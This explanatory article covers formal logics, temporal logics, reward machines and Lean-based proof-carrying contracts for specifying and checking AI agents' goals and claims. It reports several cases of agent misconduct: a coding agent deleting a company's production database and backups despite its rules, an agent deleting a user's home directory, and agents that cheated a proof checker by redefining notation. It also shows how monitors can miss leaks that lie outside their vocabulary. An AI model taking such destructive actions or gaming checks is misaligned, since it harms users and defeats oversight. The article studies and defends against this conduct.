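# Formal specification languages for the goals and factual claims of AI systems

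## What does it mean to specify a goal or a claim formally?

A formal specification is a statement of what must hold of a system's behaviour, or of the world it acts on, in a language with exact rules for grammar and meaning. Engineers write specifications this way so that a program can check them. *Foundations* (Avigad, 2021), an introduction to the logic behind proof-checking software, describes three steps: write a mathematical description of the system, write a mathematical statement of the properties it should have, and prove that the system has them. The languages come from mathematical logic, and computer scientists have applied them to hardware and software for decades. Researchers now want to apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as database calls or payments, and the order in which to take them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi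 and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, all from 2022 or later, on specifying, checking and enforcing what such agents do.

Most people who use an agent write to it in English. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions against destructive commands. One of the rules, as the agent repeated it in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, concerned "destructive/irreversible git commands", but the deletion did not go through git, a tool for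 tracking versions of code. A human reader would probably say that the spirit of the rule covered the deletion anyway, but a program cannot determine that from the wording.

A reward signal, by contrast, is a number that developers attach to a model's behaviour during training so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Dantas and colleagues class training objectives as soft constraints, along with the written "constitutions" on which some developers train their models. Such methods influence what a model tends to do but guarantee nothing about a particular run. A formal condition is either true or false of a run. If a program can work out which, another program can use the answer to refuse an action. Barke and Murali (2026) write in *Agents as Software* that anyone who only wants to convey a requirement can do it in plain English, and that the reason to use a logic is the algorithms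 that come with it.

### A small language for an office agent

Suppose that an office agent has the following assignment. It must make a backup of a customer database, never expose the backup, and finally report that the backup is encrypted. Three predicates, which are symbols for properties, are enough to begin with:

- Backup(x): x is a backup of the customer database.
- Exposed(x): someone without authorisation can read x.
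- Encrypted(x): nobody can read the contents of x without a key.

The letter x is a variable, a placeholder for any object at all. Let b be a name for the backup. Five logical words then build larger formulas out of these parts:

- "not": ¬Exposed(b), b is not exposed.
- "and": Backup(b) ∧ Encrypted(b), b is a backup and b is encrypted.
- "if": Backup(b) → Encrypted(b), if b is a backup, then b is encrypted.
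- "for all": ∀x (Backup(x) → Encrypted(x)), every backup is encrypted.
- "there is": ∃x (Backup(x) ∧ Encrypted(x)), at least one backup is encrypted.

A formal language's grammar determines which strings of symbols count as formulas, and it gives each formula exactly one reading. An English sentence can have more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which a reader can group in two ways. Writing it in symbols requires choosing between (A ∧ B) ∨ C and A ∧ (B ∨ C), where ∧ stands for "and" and ∨ for "or".

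Grammar alone doesn't give the symbols meaning, so logicians use a structure, which consists of a nonempty domain of objects and an interpretation that connects the symbols to those objects. (Textbooks often call this a "model", which is confusing when AI models are also under discussion.) For example, a domain might contain three files, monday.db, tuesday.db and notes.txt. In this interpretation, Backup applies to the two database files, Encrypted applies only to monday.db, Exposed applies to nothing, and b names monday.db. Encrypted(b) is then true, because the file that b names is encrypted. The formula ∀x (Backup(x) → Encrypted(x)) is true only if the part in the outer parentheses is true for every file. An "if" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so monday.db passes, notes.txt passes because it isn't a backup, and tuesday.db fails. The whole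 formula is therefore false, but it would become true if tuesday.db were encrypted.

A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from the premises or earlier steps by a fixed rule. One rule allows the step from ∀x (Backup(x) → Encrypted(x)) to Backup(b) → Encrypted(b), and another allows the step from that and Backup(b) to Encrypted(b). The rules are sound, meaning that in any structure where the premises are true, the conclusion is also true. Proof is attractive for safety because a few lines can cover infinitely many situations, which nobody could test one by one. But a proof doesn't involve inspecting any files, so if a premise is false of the real server, the conclusion may be false too.

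### Goals, constraints, claims and reports

The office agent's assignment mixes several kinds of thing. That a backup should come to exist is a goal, a condition for the agent to bring about. That nobody should ever expose it is a constraint, which must hold throughout the run. A goal together with the constraints on how the agent reaches it makes up a task. "The backup is encrypted" is a factual claim, true or false whoever makes it. With the name b, the simplest versions are very short:

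- Goal: Backup(b)
- Constraint: ¬Exposed(b), at every moment of the run
- Factual claim: Encrypted(b)

The words "at every moment" have no symbol yet; temporal logic supplies operators for "always" and "eventually".

A report is the event of someone making a claim, and it can occur even when the claim is false. According to the overview *Speech act theory*, philosophers have long asked how expressing a proposition relates to asserting it, and Aristotle already separated the meaning of words from the assertiveness of a declarative sentence. The assignment requires the agent to report that the backup is encrypted, and the agent can do that by sending a message while the file sits unencrypted on a disk. Whoever checks the work can use the message log to confirm that the agent made the report, but not that the backup is encrypted.

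Goals and claims also differ in what should change when they don't match the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a shopper with a list, and a detective who follows him and lists what is in his basket. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, says that if list and basket disagree, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. Similarly, if no backup exists at the end of the run, the agent has failed but the goal stands. If the backup is unencrypted, the claim was wrong and somebody should withdraw it. So one checks a goal against what happens over the run, and a claim against how things are at the time it concerns.

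Nothing in a formula shows whether it is a goal or a claim. Course slides from the University of Washington illustrate this with two airport signs taken from the software engineer Michael Jackson, "Shoes must be worn" and "Dogs must be carried". In logic, the second becomes a formula stating that every dog on the escalator is carried. That is a statement of fact, whereas the sign expresses a wish. Whoever writes a specification therefore has to record separately whether each formula is a goal or a claim.

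Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, built a method on this distinction. He separates the requirement R, a condition that the customer wants to make true, from the environment assertion E, which is true whatever the machine does. Between them comes S, a condition on the events and states that machine and environment share. His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the machine controls only the motor and reads only the sensors. It can still do the job, because the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, the car halts a quarter of an inch short of the floor. Jackson writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, which means that R follows by proof from E and S together. (He keeps the word "specification" for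 S alone; writers on AI agents use it more broadly.)

The office agent is in the same position as the lift controller. It calls a storage service with an encryption option switched on and relies on the assertion that the service encrypts whatever arrives with that option. If the assertion is false, R will fail even if the agent satisfies S.

### Four ways to check

The most limited kind of check tests a single run. A program evaluates the formula on the run's trace, which is the sequence of states that the run passed through. Dantas and colleagues consider this useful for audits and for learning from mistakes, though it comes too late to prevent harm, and a good result covers only that run. The result also depends on what the log contains. Barke and Murali imagine an agent that is allowed to answer an e-mail once it has read it. The agent reads the e-mail, leaks a password and sends the answer.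 If the vocabulary covers only reading and sending, the trace omits the leak and satisfies the formula.

A monitor checks a run as it happens and can intervene. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent tries to refund an order, but the monitor's record shows that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks about the return. However, a monitor can check only what has happened so far. It can detect an exposed backup at the moment of exposure, or block the action that would expose it, but while the run continues it cannot determine that the agent has failed to make a backup, because the agent may still make one.

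It is much more ambitious to prove, before the agent starts, that every possible run will satisfy a property. This requires a description of everything the agent might do and, where the outcome depends on the surroundings, a world model, which is a formal description of how the environment responds. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would base the safety of powerful systems on proofs of this kind. Dantas and colleagues count 15 studies that check before execution, but most need a finite workflow laid out in advance, which an agent that improvises its plan does not have. The result is also only as good as the description, for the same reason that Jackson's R depends on E.

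In the last kind of check, one party, human or machine, supplies a proof, and a checker goes through it step by step. Avigad explains that most proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, do this checking in a small core called the kernel, and that some can export proofs for independent checkers to verify. In many of these programs the language is a dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Nobody has to trust the supplier, which is useful if the supplier is an AI system with an interest in the verdict, but the check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

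How far a program can get unaided depends on whether the question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Evaluating a formula of the kind above in a structure of three files is decidable because the program can go through the files. Questions about what follows from a set of axioms can be undecidable. Avigad asks the reader to imagine a theory that can express "this program halts" and that proves exactly the true sentences of that form. An algorithm that decided what the theory proves would also decide which programs halt, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A program can still search through all possible proofs and will find one if it exists, but the search may never end if there is none.

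Even quite small languages have this problem. Provability in first-order logic, the logic of the five words above, is already undecidable when the vocabulary is a single two-place predicate, such as CopyOf(x, y). Other restrictions restore decidability. For example, arithmetic on the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is decidable, which helps when reasoning about a spending limit. Checking a finished proof is still mechanical, even in languages where no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists.

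### The trouble with b

The three short formulas for the office agent all rely on the name b, which is a problem because classical logic requires every name to denote some object in the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that free logics drop this rule. Before the agent starts work there may be no backup, but b must still denote something. If it denotes notes.txt, then ¬Exposed(b) is true and a monitor would find nothing wrong, even though the formula describes a text file rather than a backup. If the agent then makes a good backup in a new file, Backup(b) stays false until someone reassigns the name.

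The formulas can also miss an exposed file when there are two backups. If b names monday.db, the agent can encrypt that file and keep it private while tuesday.db is exposed on a public server, and all three formulas will still be true. Quantifying over all backups, as in ∀x (Backup(x) → ¬Exposed(x)), covers both files, but this formula is also true when there are no backups, because it then applies to nothing.

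Agents get this wrong in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for the temporary backup and deleted it.

The English phrase "the backup" suggests that there is exactly one. The formula ∃y (Backup(y) ∧ ∀z (Backup(z) → z = y)) makes this explicit by stating that there is a backup and every backup is identical to it. In the procedure Avigad describes, a mathematician proves a formula of this form before introducing a symbol for "the" object. The person writing the office agent's specification cannot work in that order, because when the agent starts there may be no backup yet, or a dozen old ones.

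## How are goals and tasks written in temporal logic?

The office agent's formulas still have no symbol for "at every moment". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds operators for it and for "eventually". To set aside the trouble with b for now, let b name a fixed place on the server, such as /backups/customers.db, which has its name even while it is empty. Backup(b) is then false until the agent puts a copy of the database there.

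LTL treats Backup(b) as a single unit, an atomic proposition, which is true or false in each state of a trace. Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let φ and ψ stand for any formulas. The temporal operators have these truth conditions at state i:

- X φ ("next"): there is a state i + 1, and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true at state i or at some later state, and φ is true at every state from i up to the one just before it.
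- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true at state i or at some later state.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true at state i and at every later state.

"Next" and "until" (U) are enough to define "eventually" (F) and "always" (G). F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, which means "it is not the case that φ eventually fails". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at state 0.

### The backup task on a short trace

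One more proposition is necessary, Reported, which is true in a state if the agent is sending the message that the backup is encrypted. The task then becomes a single formula:

F (Backup(b) ∧ F Reported) ∧ G ¬Exposed(b)

In English, at some point b is a backup and the report comes then or later, and nobody without authorisation can ever read b. Here is a run of four states:

| State | What the agent does | Backup(b) | Exposed(b) | Reported | F Reported | Backup(b) ∧ F Reported |
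|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts | false | false | false | true | false |
| 1 | copies the database | true | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | encrypts the copy | true | false | false | true | true |
| 3 | sends the report | true | false | true | true | true |

Evaluation starts with the innermost part of the formula. Reported is true at state 3, so F Reported is true there and at every earlier state. Backup(b) ∧ F Reported is true from state 1 on, and one such state is enough to make the first half of the formula true at state 0. Exposed(b) is false at every state, so the second half is also true, and the trace satisfies the task.

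If the file were public at state 2, even briefly, G ¬Exposed(b) would be false at state 0, and nothing the agent did afterwards could make it true. If the agent sent its only report at state 0, before copying anything, no state would have both a backup and a report still to come, so the first half would be false.

The formula is weaker than the English assignment, though. An agent could copy the database at state 1, delete the copy at state 2 and report at state 3, and the formula would still be true. F (Backup(b) ∧ Reported) requires the backup to exist when the report goes out. Neither version includes Encrypted(b), so both can be true even if the report is false.

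### Patterns that recur

F Backup(b) expresses the goal of reaching a condition, and G ¬Exposed(b) expresses the goal of avoiding one. The combined formula ¬Exposed(b) U Backup(b) requires the agent to reach the goal and avoid exposure until then, but it does not restrict what happens once the backup exists.

A response pattern connects a trigger to something that must follow it. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing household robots, includes the rule that a stove, once on, must eventually be turned off, written G (StoveOn → F ¬StoveOn). The rule sets no deadline, so a robot that leaves the stove on for a week before turning it off still satisfies the rule.

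Ordering rules are common for agents that call software tools. Barke and Murali list several, among them that an agent may not delete a resource it has not been shown to own, and that nobody may use a permission after it is revoked. The permission rule is written G (Revoked → G ¬Used). The deletion rule is usually written (¬Delete U Owns) ∨ G ¬Delete. The second part is needed because "until" requires Owns to become true at some point, so an agent that never owns or deletes anything would violate ¬Delete U Owns alone.

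### Runs that end

Pnueli's logic interprets formulas over infinite traces, which suits a server that should run indefinitely. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published LTLf, a version that uses the same formulas but interprets them over finite traces. An agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions, so Dantas and colleagues use LTLf to define when a plan satisfies a safety property.

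At the last state of a run, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next state. *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) therefore also defines a "weak next", N φ, as ¬X ¬φ, which is always true at the last state. A run that ends with a copy would fail the rule "after every copy, the next step is encryption" if the rule used X, but pass if it used N.

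Some formulas also lose their distinct meanings on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F Backup(b) means that b is a valid backup infinitely often, while F G Backup(b) means that b is always a valid backup from some moment on. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when Backup(b) is true in the last state. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats De Giacomo and Vardi's general warning that directly nested temporal operators give uninteresting formulas in LTLf. Anyone who moves a specification from infinite to finite traces has to recheck such formulas, because they are still grammatical after their meaning changes.

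### Deadlines, quantities and probabilities

LTL has no clock and no numbers. Signal temporal logic, from work by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004, adds both. Suppose that making the backup must not slow the company's server:

G[0,600] (load < 80)

This formula is true if the load stays below 80 per cent at every moment of the next 600 seconds. The logic also gives the formula a numerical value, which is the smallest value of 80 minus the load during that time. If the load peaks at 74, the value is 6, and if it peaks at 83, the value is −3. A run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. An engineer can use the size of the value to distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one. For F, the value is the largest difference instead of the smallest. Zhan and colleagues would like to add this logic to their system to express limits on speed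 and force. They leave out timed rules for now because current household simulators do not keep time accurately enough.

Probabilistic temporal logic states how likely a condition must be. The best-known version is called PCTL, and one of its formulas is:

P≥0.99 [G ¬Exposed(b)]

This formula describes a world model that assigns a probability to each possible next state, so no single trace can make it true or false. It is true if the runs that never expose the file b have a total probability of at least 0.99. Suppose that each upload exposes b with probability 0.004, independently of the others. With two uploads, the chance of no exposure is 0.996² ≈ 0.992 and the formula is true. With three, the chance falls to 0.996³ ≈ 0.988 and the formula is false.

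Zhan and colleagues decided against the standard tools for checking PCTL formulas, partly because those tools need a probabilistic model of the system, and nobody has a tractable one for the outputs of a large AI model. They instead use computation tree logic (CTL), a related logic without probabilities that describes a branching tree of possible runs. In CTL, AG φ means that φ is true at all times on all branches, and EF φ means that at least one branch reaches a state where φ is true.

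### A planning language

Planning researchers usually write goals in a different kind of language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL author lists the actions, each with a precondition that must hold before it and the effects it has, and then gives a goal:

```
(:action encrypt
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (backup ?f)
  :effect (encrypted ?f))

(:goal (and (backup b) (encrypted b)))
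```

A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is true. The list of actions amounts to a world model, which an LTL formula lacks. But the goal is a condition on the final state only, so a plan that publishes b for an hour and then withdraws it would achieve this goal. The author can prevent this by adding a predicate, was-exposed, that every publishing action makes true and no action makes false, and requiring it to be false at the end. PDDL 3, a later version, allows constraints on the whole run, including a form of "always".

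Language models could in principle translate English requests into PDDL, but Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of such translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

### From a formula to an automaton, and to a reward

To check the backup formula, a program doesn't need to store the whole trace. It can use a finite automaton, a device with a few internal states that moves between them as each state of the trace comes in. Four are enough here:

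- Waiting: b has not yet been a backup. The automaton starts here.
- Copied: b has been a backup, but no report has followed.
- Done: the report has come, at the same moment as the backup or later.
- Failed: b has been exposed. No transition leads out.

On the example trace, the automaton is in Waiting after state 0, in Copied after states 1 and 2, and in Done after state 3. A finite trace satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton ends in Done. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but in practice it is often small. Infinite traces have no end, so the verdict depends on which internal states the automaton visits infinitely often.

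An automaton can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the present state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present step.

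Many ordinary tasks need a reward that depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot in a grid of offices that should fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot has picked up the coffee, which its position doesn't show. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. The one for this task starts in state u₀, moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee, and outputs a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward for each step, which makes the reward Markov, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The learner can also use the machine's structure, for example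 to split the task into two stages.

The automaton for the backup task becomes a reward machine if it gives a reward of 1 on entering Done, provided that the run ends there. Reward machines cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these machines can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, patterns of the kind used in text search.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

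Reinforcement learning researchers often assume the "reward hypothesis", that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this for Markov rewards. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, and proves that for each type there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the maximum and every other policy earns less.

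In an environment with two states and two actions, no Markov reward can express the task "use each action in exactly one state". Two policies are acceptable, action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, because the best choice in one state doesn't depend on what the agent did in the other. Using the same action in both states is then also optimal, which the task excludes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it can be defined by listing the permitted actions for each state and allowing every combination of them.

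On a grid where the state is the agent's position, the task "always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason. LTL can express it in one line, with a proposition for each move: G Left ∨ G Right ∨ G Up ∨ G Down.

How much this counts against rewards depends on the assumptions. Abel and colleagues consider finite environments, deterministic policies and deterministic rewards, and compare policies by their expected discounted reward from the start state. Most importantly, the designer may not add anything to the state. If the state also recorded the direction of the first move, a simple penalty for any other direction would express the grid task. The difficulty therefore comes from the state's lack of memory rather than from a defect in numerical rewards as such. Such tasks aren't rare, however. When the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they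 found some sets with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a reward for a given task or reports that none exists.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL objective in any finite Markov decision process has a suitable reward machine, which adds memory to the reward, and that it can be constructed without knowing the transition probabilities. In one example, a car that maximises its average reward over an endless run should visit a petrol station exactly once, written ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p). Under any Markov reward, a car that never refuels does as well as one that makes a single trip and then idles forever, because one trip has no effect on the average. A reward machine can instead track whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and give a reward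 of 1 per step only after exactly one visit.

### Objectives that a learner cannot guarantee

Even with a correct reward, a learner has only finite experience. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which formulas an algorithm can learn to satisfy with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. The algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every finite environment, even though the algorithm does not know the transition probabilities.

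They prove that this is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its verdict is always settled after some fixed number of steps H. "b is a backup within 100 steps" is finitary. F Backup(b) and G ¬Exposed(b) are not, because the first backup or exposure may come after any fixed number of steps.

Suppose a learner has two buttons and must eventually reach a state h. In world A, each press of the left button leads to h with probability p, each press of the right button leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In world B, the buttons are swapped. In either world, pressing the correct button repeatedly reaches h with probability 1. But until a press has an effect, the learner has no evidence about which world it is in, and the chance of seeing an effect within N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any fixed N, this chance approaches zero as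 p does.

Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound from this on the number of presses, N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and about 161,000 if p is one in a hundred thousand. The learner does not have the value of p, so it cannot determine when to stop.

The result is severe because the guarantee has to cover every environment. Yang and colleagues point out that a guarantee is possible again if the smallest transition probability is known in advance. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) proves one for all LTL objectives, but its sample size also depends on the environment's "recurrence time", roughly how long a finite run must be before it resembles the long-run behaviour. Engineers rarely know the recurrence time of a real office network, so it is more practical to put a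 deadline in the specification. The theorem also applies only to learning from samples, so engineers can still check a finished trace against G ¬Exposed(b).

### Testing household robots against formulas

SENTINEL applies temporal logic at three levels to robots controlled by a language model or vision-language model. In the semantic test, the model translates an English safety rule into LTL, and a program checks whether the result is logically equivalent to a reference formula. A typical rule is that a microwave is never on with metal inside, written G ¬(On(microwave) ∧ HasMetal(microwave)). In the plan test, the model writes a high-level plan for a household task, and a program checks the plan against the LTL rules. In the trajectory test, a simulated robot carries out the model's actions. Zhan and colleagues sample five runs per task, merge them into a tree and check the tree with CTL.

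These are the results for four of the language models, in per cent:

| Model | Translations equivalent to the reference | Plans that succeed and are safe | Runs that succeed and are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model must understand the safety rules accurately before it can plan safely. This fits the results for the small models they tested, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored about 1 per cent on both translation and planning. But among the four models above, the two best translators did worst when the robot had to act. The drop in scores from the planning test to the trajectory test is also hard to interpret, because the trajectory test uses a different simulator with more detailed physics and a larger set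 of tasks.

For anyone building an agent, the most useful finding is probably that feedback from a formal checker improved safety more than feedback from a model judge. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its behaviour up to three times, using either the checker's counterexamples or comments from a judge, which was a second copy of the model. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the checker and by 5.2 with the judge, while task success rose by about the same amount with either. In nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs, the judge either missed the problem or misidentified it. Some of the checker's advantage may come from the scoring, since its feedback and the safety scores appear to use the same formulas.

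This feedback gives the agent a chance to find another way to the goal, which blocking its actions may not. A filter can enforce G ¬Exposed(b), but it cannot make F Backup(b) true. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a filter stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

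Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL doesn't prove that a robot is safe, because a violation may occur in a run they didn't sample. The simulator also supplies the truth value of every atomic proposition, such as whether there is metal in the microwave. A robot in a real kitchen would have to infer these values from its sensors, and current models are unreliable at similar judgements. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which thirteen detectors based on vision-language models judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

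## How are goals and tasks written in type theory?

LTL treats "b is a backup" as a single unit, so no LTL formula can relate the contents of an encrypted file to those of the file it came from. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about existing checks on AI agents: temporal logic cannot model properties that depend on data, and checks based on automatic solvers struggle with higher-order reasoning, which concerns functions and properties themselves. The criticism of temporal logic applies mainly to plain LTL, because signal temporal logic does compare numbers. *Lean4Agent* instead uses Lean, a proof assistant whose language is a dependent type theory.

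### From types to statements

A type classifies expressions. The number 3 has type Nat, the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A function that takes a file and returns a file has type File → File. The line "encrypt : File → File" declares such a function, and the colon means "has type". If monday is a file, a type checker accepts the expression "encrypt monday" and rejects "encrypt 3", without running either. Avigad adds that types let people write less, because a system can infer from the types of x and y which kind of addition x + y stands for.

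Simple types specify little about what a function does. A function that encrypts a file and one that erases its contents both have type File → File.

A dependent type can mention a value. Let Bytes n be the type of strings of exactly n bytes. Bytes 16 and Bytes 32 are then different types, and a cipher whose key must have type Bytes 32 cannot receive a 16-byte key. The type of a function's result can also depend on its argument. For example, a function that returns a string of n zeros has this type:

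(n : Nat) → Bytes n

A function of type (n : Nat) → Bytes n takes any number n and returns a string of n bytes. A member of the pair type (n : Nat) × Bytes n is a number n and a string of exactly n bytes. The pair type would suit an incoming message whose length the programmer cannot know in advance.

The connection with logic comes from treating a statement as a type and its proofs as the members of that type. "Encrypted monday" is then a type that has a member if there is a proof that monday is encrypted, and has none otherwise. This is the Curry–Howard correspondence, which Avigad attributes to Haskell Curry, William Howard, William Tait and N. G. de Bruijn. The logical words from the office agent's language become ways of building types:

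| Statement | Type | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | pairs | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A → B | functions from A to B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| ∀x P(x) | (x : File) → P x | a function that returns, for each file x, a proof of P x |
| ∃x P(x) | (x : File) × P x | a file (the "witness") and a proof that P is true of it |
| ¬A | functions from A to False | a function that turns any proof of A into a member of False, a type with no members |

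The earlier argument was that if every backup is encrypted and `b` is a backup, then `b` is encrypted. In type theory, a proof of the first premise is a function `h` of type `(x : File) → Backup x → Encrypted x`, and a proof of the second is a term `hb` of type `Backup b`. Applying `h` to `b` gives a function of type `Backup b → Encrypted b`, and applying that function to `hb` gives a proof of `Encrypted b`. The whole proof is the expression `h b hb`. A program checks it by confirming that `b` is a file and that `hb` has type `Backup b`. If `hb` were a proof that a different file is a backup, the types would not match and the program would reject the expression.

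Checking a proof is therefore the same work as checking that a program passes arguments of the right types. The kernel can be small because it needs rules for building and comparing types, but no strategies for finding proofs. Lean users mostly write "tactics", commands that search for a proof expression, and the kernel checks the resulting expression. A faulty tactic cannot make a sound kernel accept a wrong proof. Avigad points out that other software translates what the user typed into the kernel's language, so the kernel may check a statement slightly different from the one the user had in mind.

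### An encrypted copy, as one type

The instruction "write a function that returns an encrypted copy of its input" becomes:

```
(x : File) → { y : File // CopyOf y x ∧ Encrypted y }
```

The part in curly brackets is a pair type. Each member is a file y paired with a proof of the statement after the slashes. A member of the whole type is a program that takes any file x and returns a file y with a proof that y is an encrypted copy of x. The file y is one possible meaning of "the copy". If the type checker accepts the program, the program satisfies the specification for every input.

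Without "CopyOf y x", a program that always returns the same encrypted blank page would also qualify. But if CopyOf requires y to have the same bytes as x, an unencrypted x can have no encrypted copy, so the type has no members and nobody can write the program. A better definition requires that decrypting y with the customer's key gives x.

The type describes only what the function returns. In a language that allows side effects, a program with this type could also post the original file on a public server. A specification for an agent has to describe how the agent's actions change the state of the system around it.

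### A contract for a travel agent

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an AI agent to attach a proof to each software tool call, showing that the call respects a formal contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997 for programs from untrusted sources.

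In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The Airlock holds the traveller's passport and a fee of 300 EUR, and the agent can act only by calling tools, such as one for booking and one for sending the passport. With x for the record of the task, the constraint is:

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked. x.rating(h) ≥ 7

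In English, spending commitments never exceed 2000 EUR including fees, nobody but the consulate receives the passport, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each booking consists of a hotel h, a night n and an amount m. The ratings come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, both of which the parties choose when they sign. The goal is:

Goal(x) ⟺ (∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3}. ∃h m. (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked) ∧ x.visa = granted

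So the goal requires a booking for each night and a visa granted by the consulate. When the agent proves the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

To determine what the agent has to prove, the contract includes a small world model for each tool T. This is a relation D_T(i, s, s′), which is true if a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′. It covers intermediate states as well as final ones, and changes that happen for other reasons during the call. Let C be the full constraint, which requires B while the contract is running, along with any deadline. A call is admissible in state s if both of these are true:

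- ∃s′ D_T(i, s, s′): the model includes at least one outcome.
- ∀s′ (D_T(i, s, s′) → C(s′)): every outcome in the model satisfies the constraint.

The first condition is needed because "every outcome satisfies the constraint" is vacuously true when the model includes no outcomes for a call. Without that condition, the Airlock would run such calls despite having no information about them.

The agent may see only part of the state, its "view" v. Its obligation is to prove that the call is admissible in every state that the view leaves open:

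∀s (Active(s) ∧ View(s) = v ∧ C(s) → the call is admissible in s)

In Lean this statement is a type, and the agent's proof must be a member of it. The state can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the full proof obligation also covers any state the Airlock's own routine operations could produce during that time.

The Airlock writes the statement itself, and the agent supplies only the proof. Otherwise an agent could redefine notation so that the statement became trivially true. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case of AI agents cheating a Lean submission system this way.

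### Two hotel bookings

In the paper's sample session, the agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, and its agent tries to book a night there for 260 EUR. The price is well within the budget, but nobody has rated the hotel, so a state that contains this booking violates the third part of B. Since the booking tool's model includes that state, the obligation is false and has no proof. The agent then asks for a rating and gets 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5.

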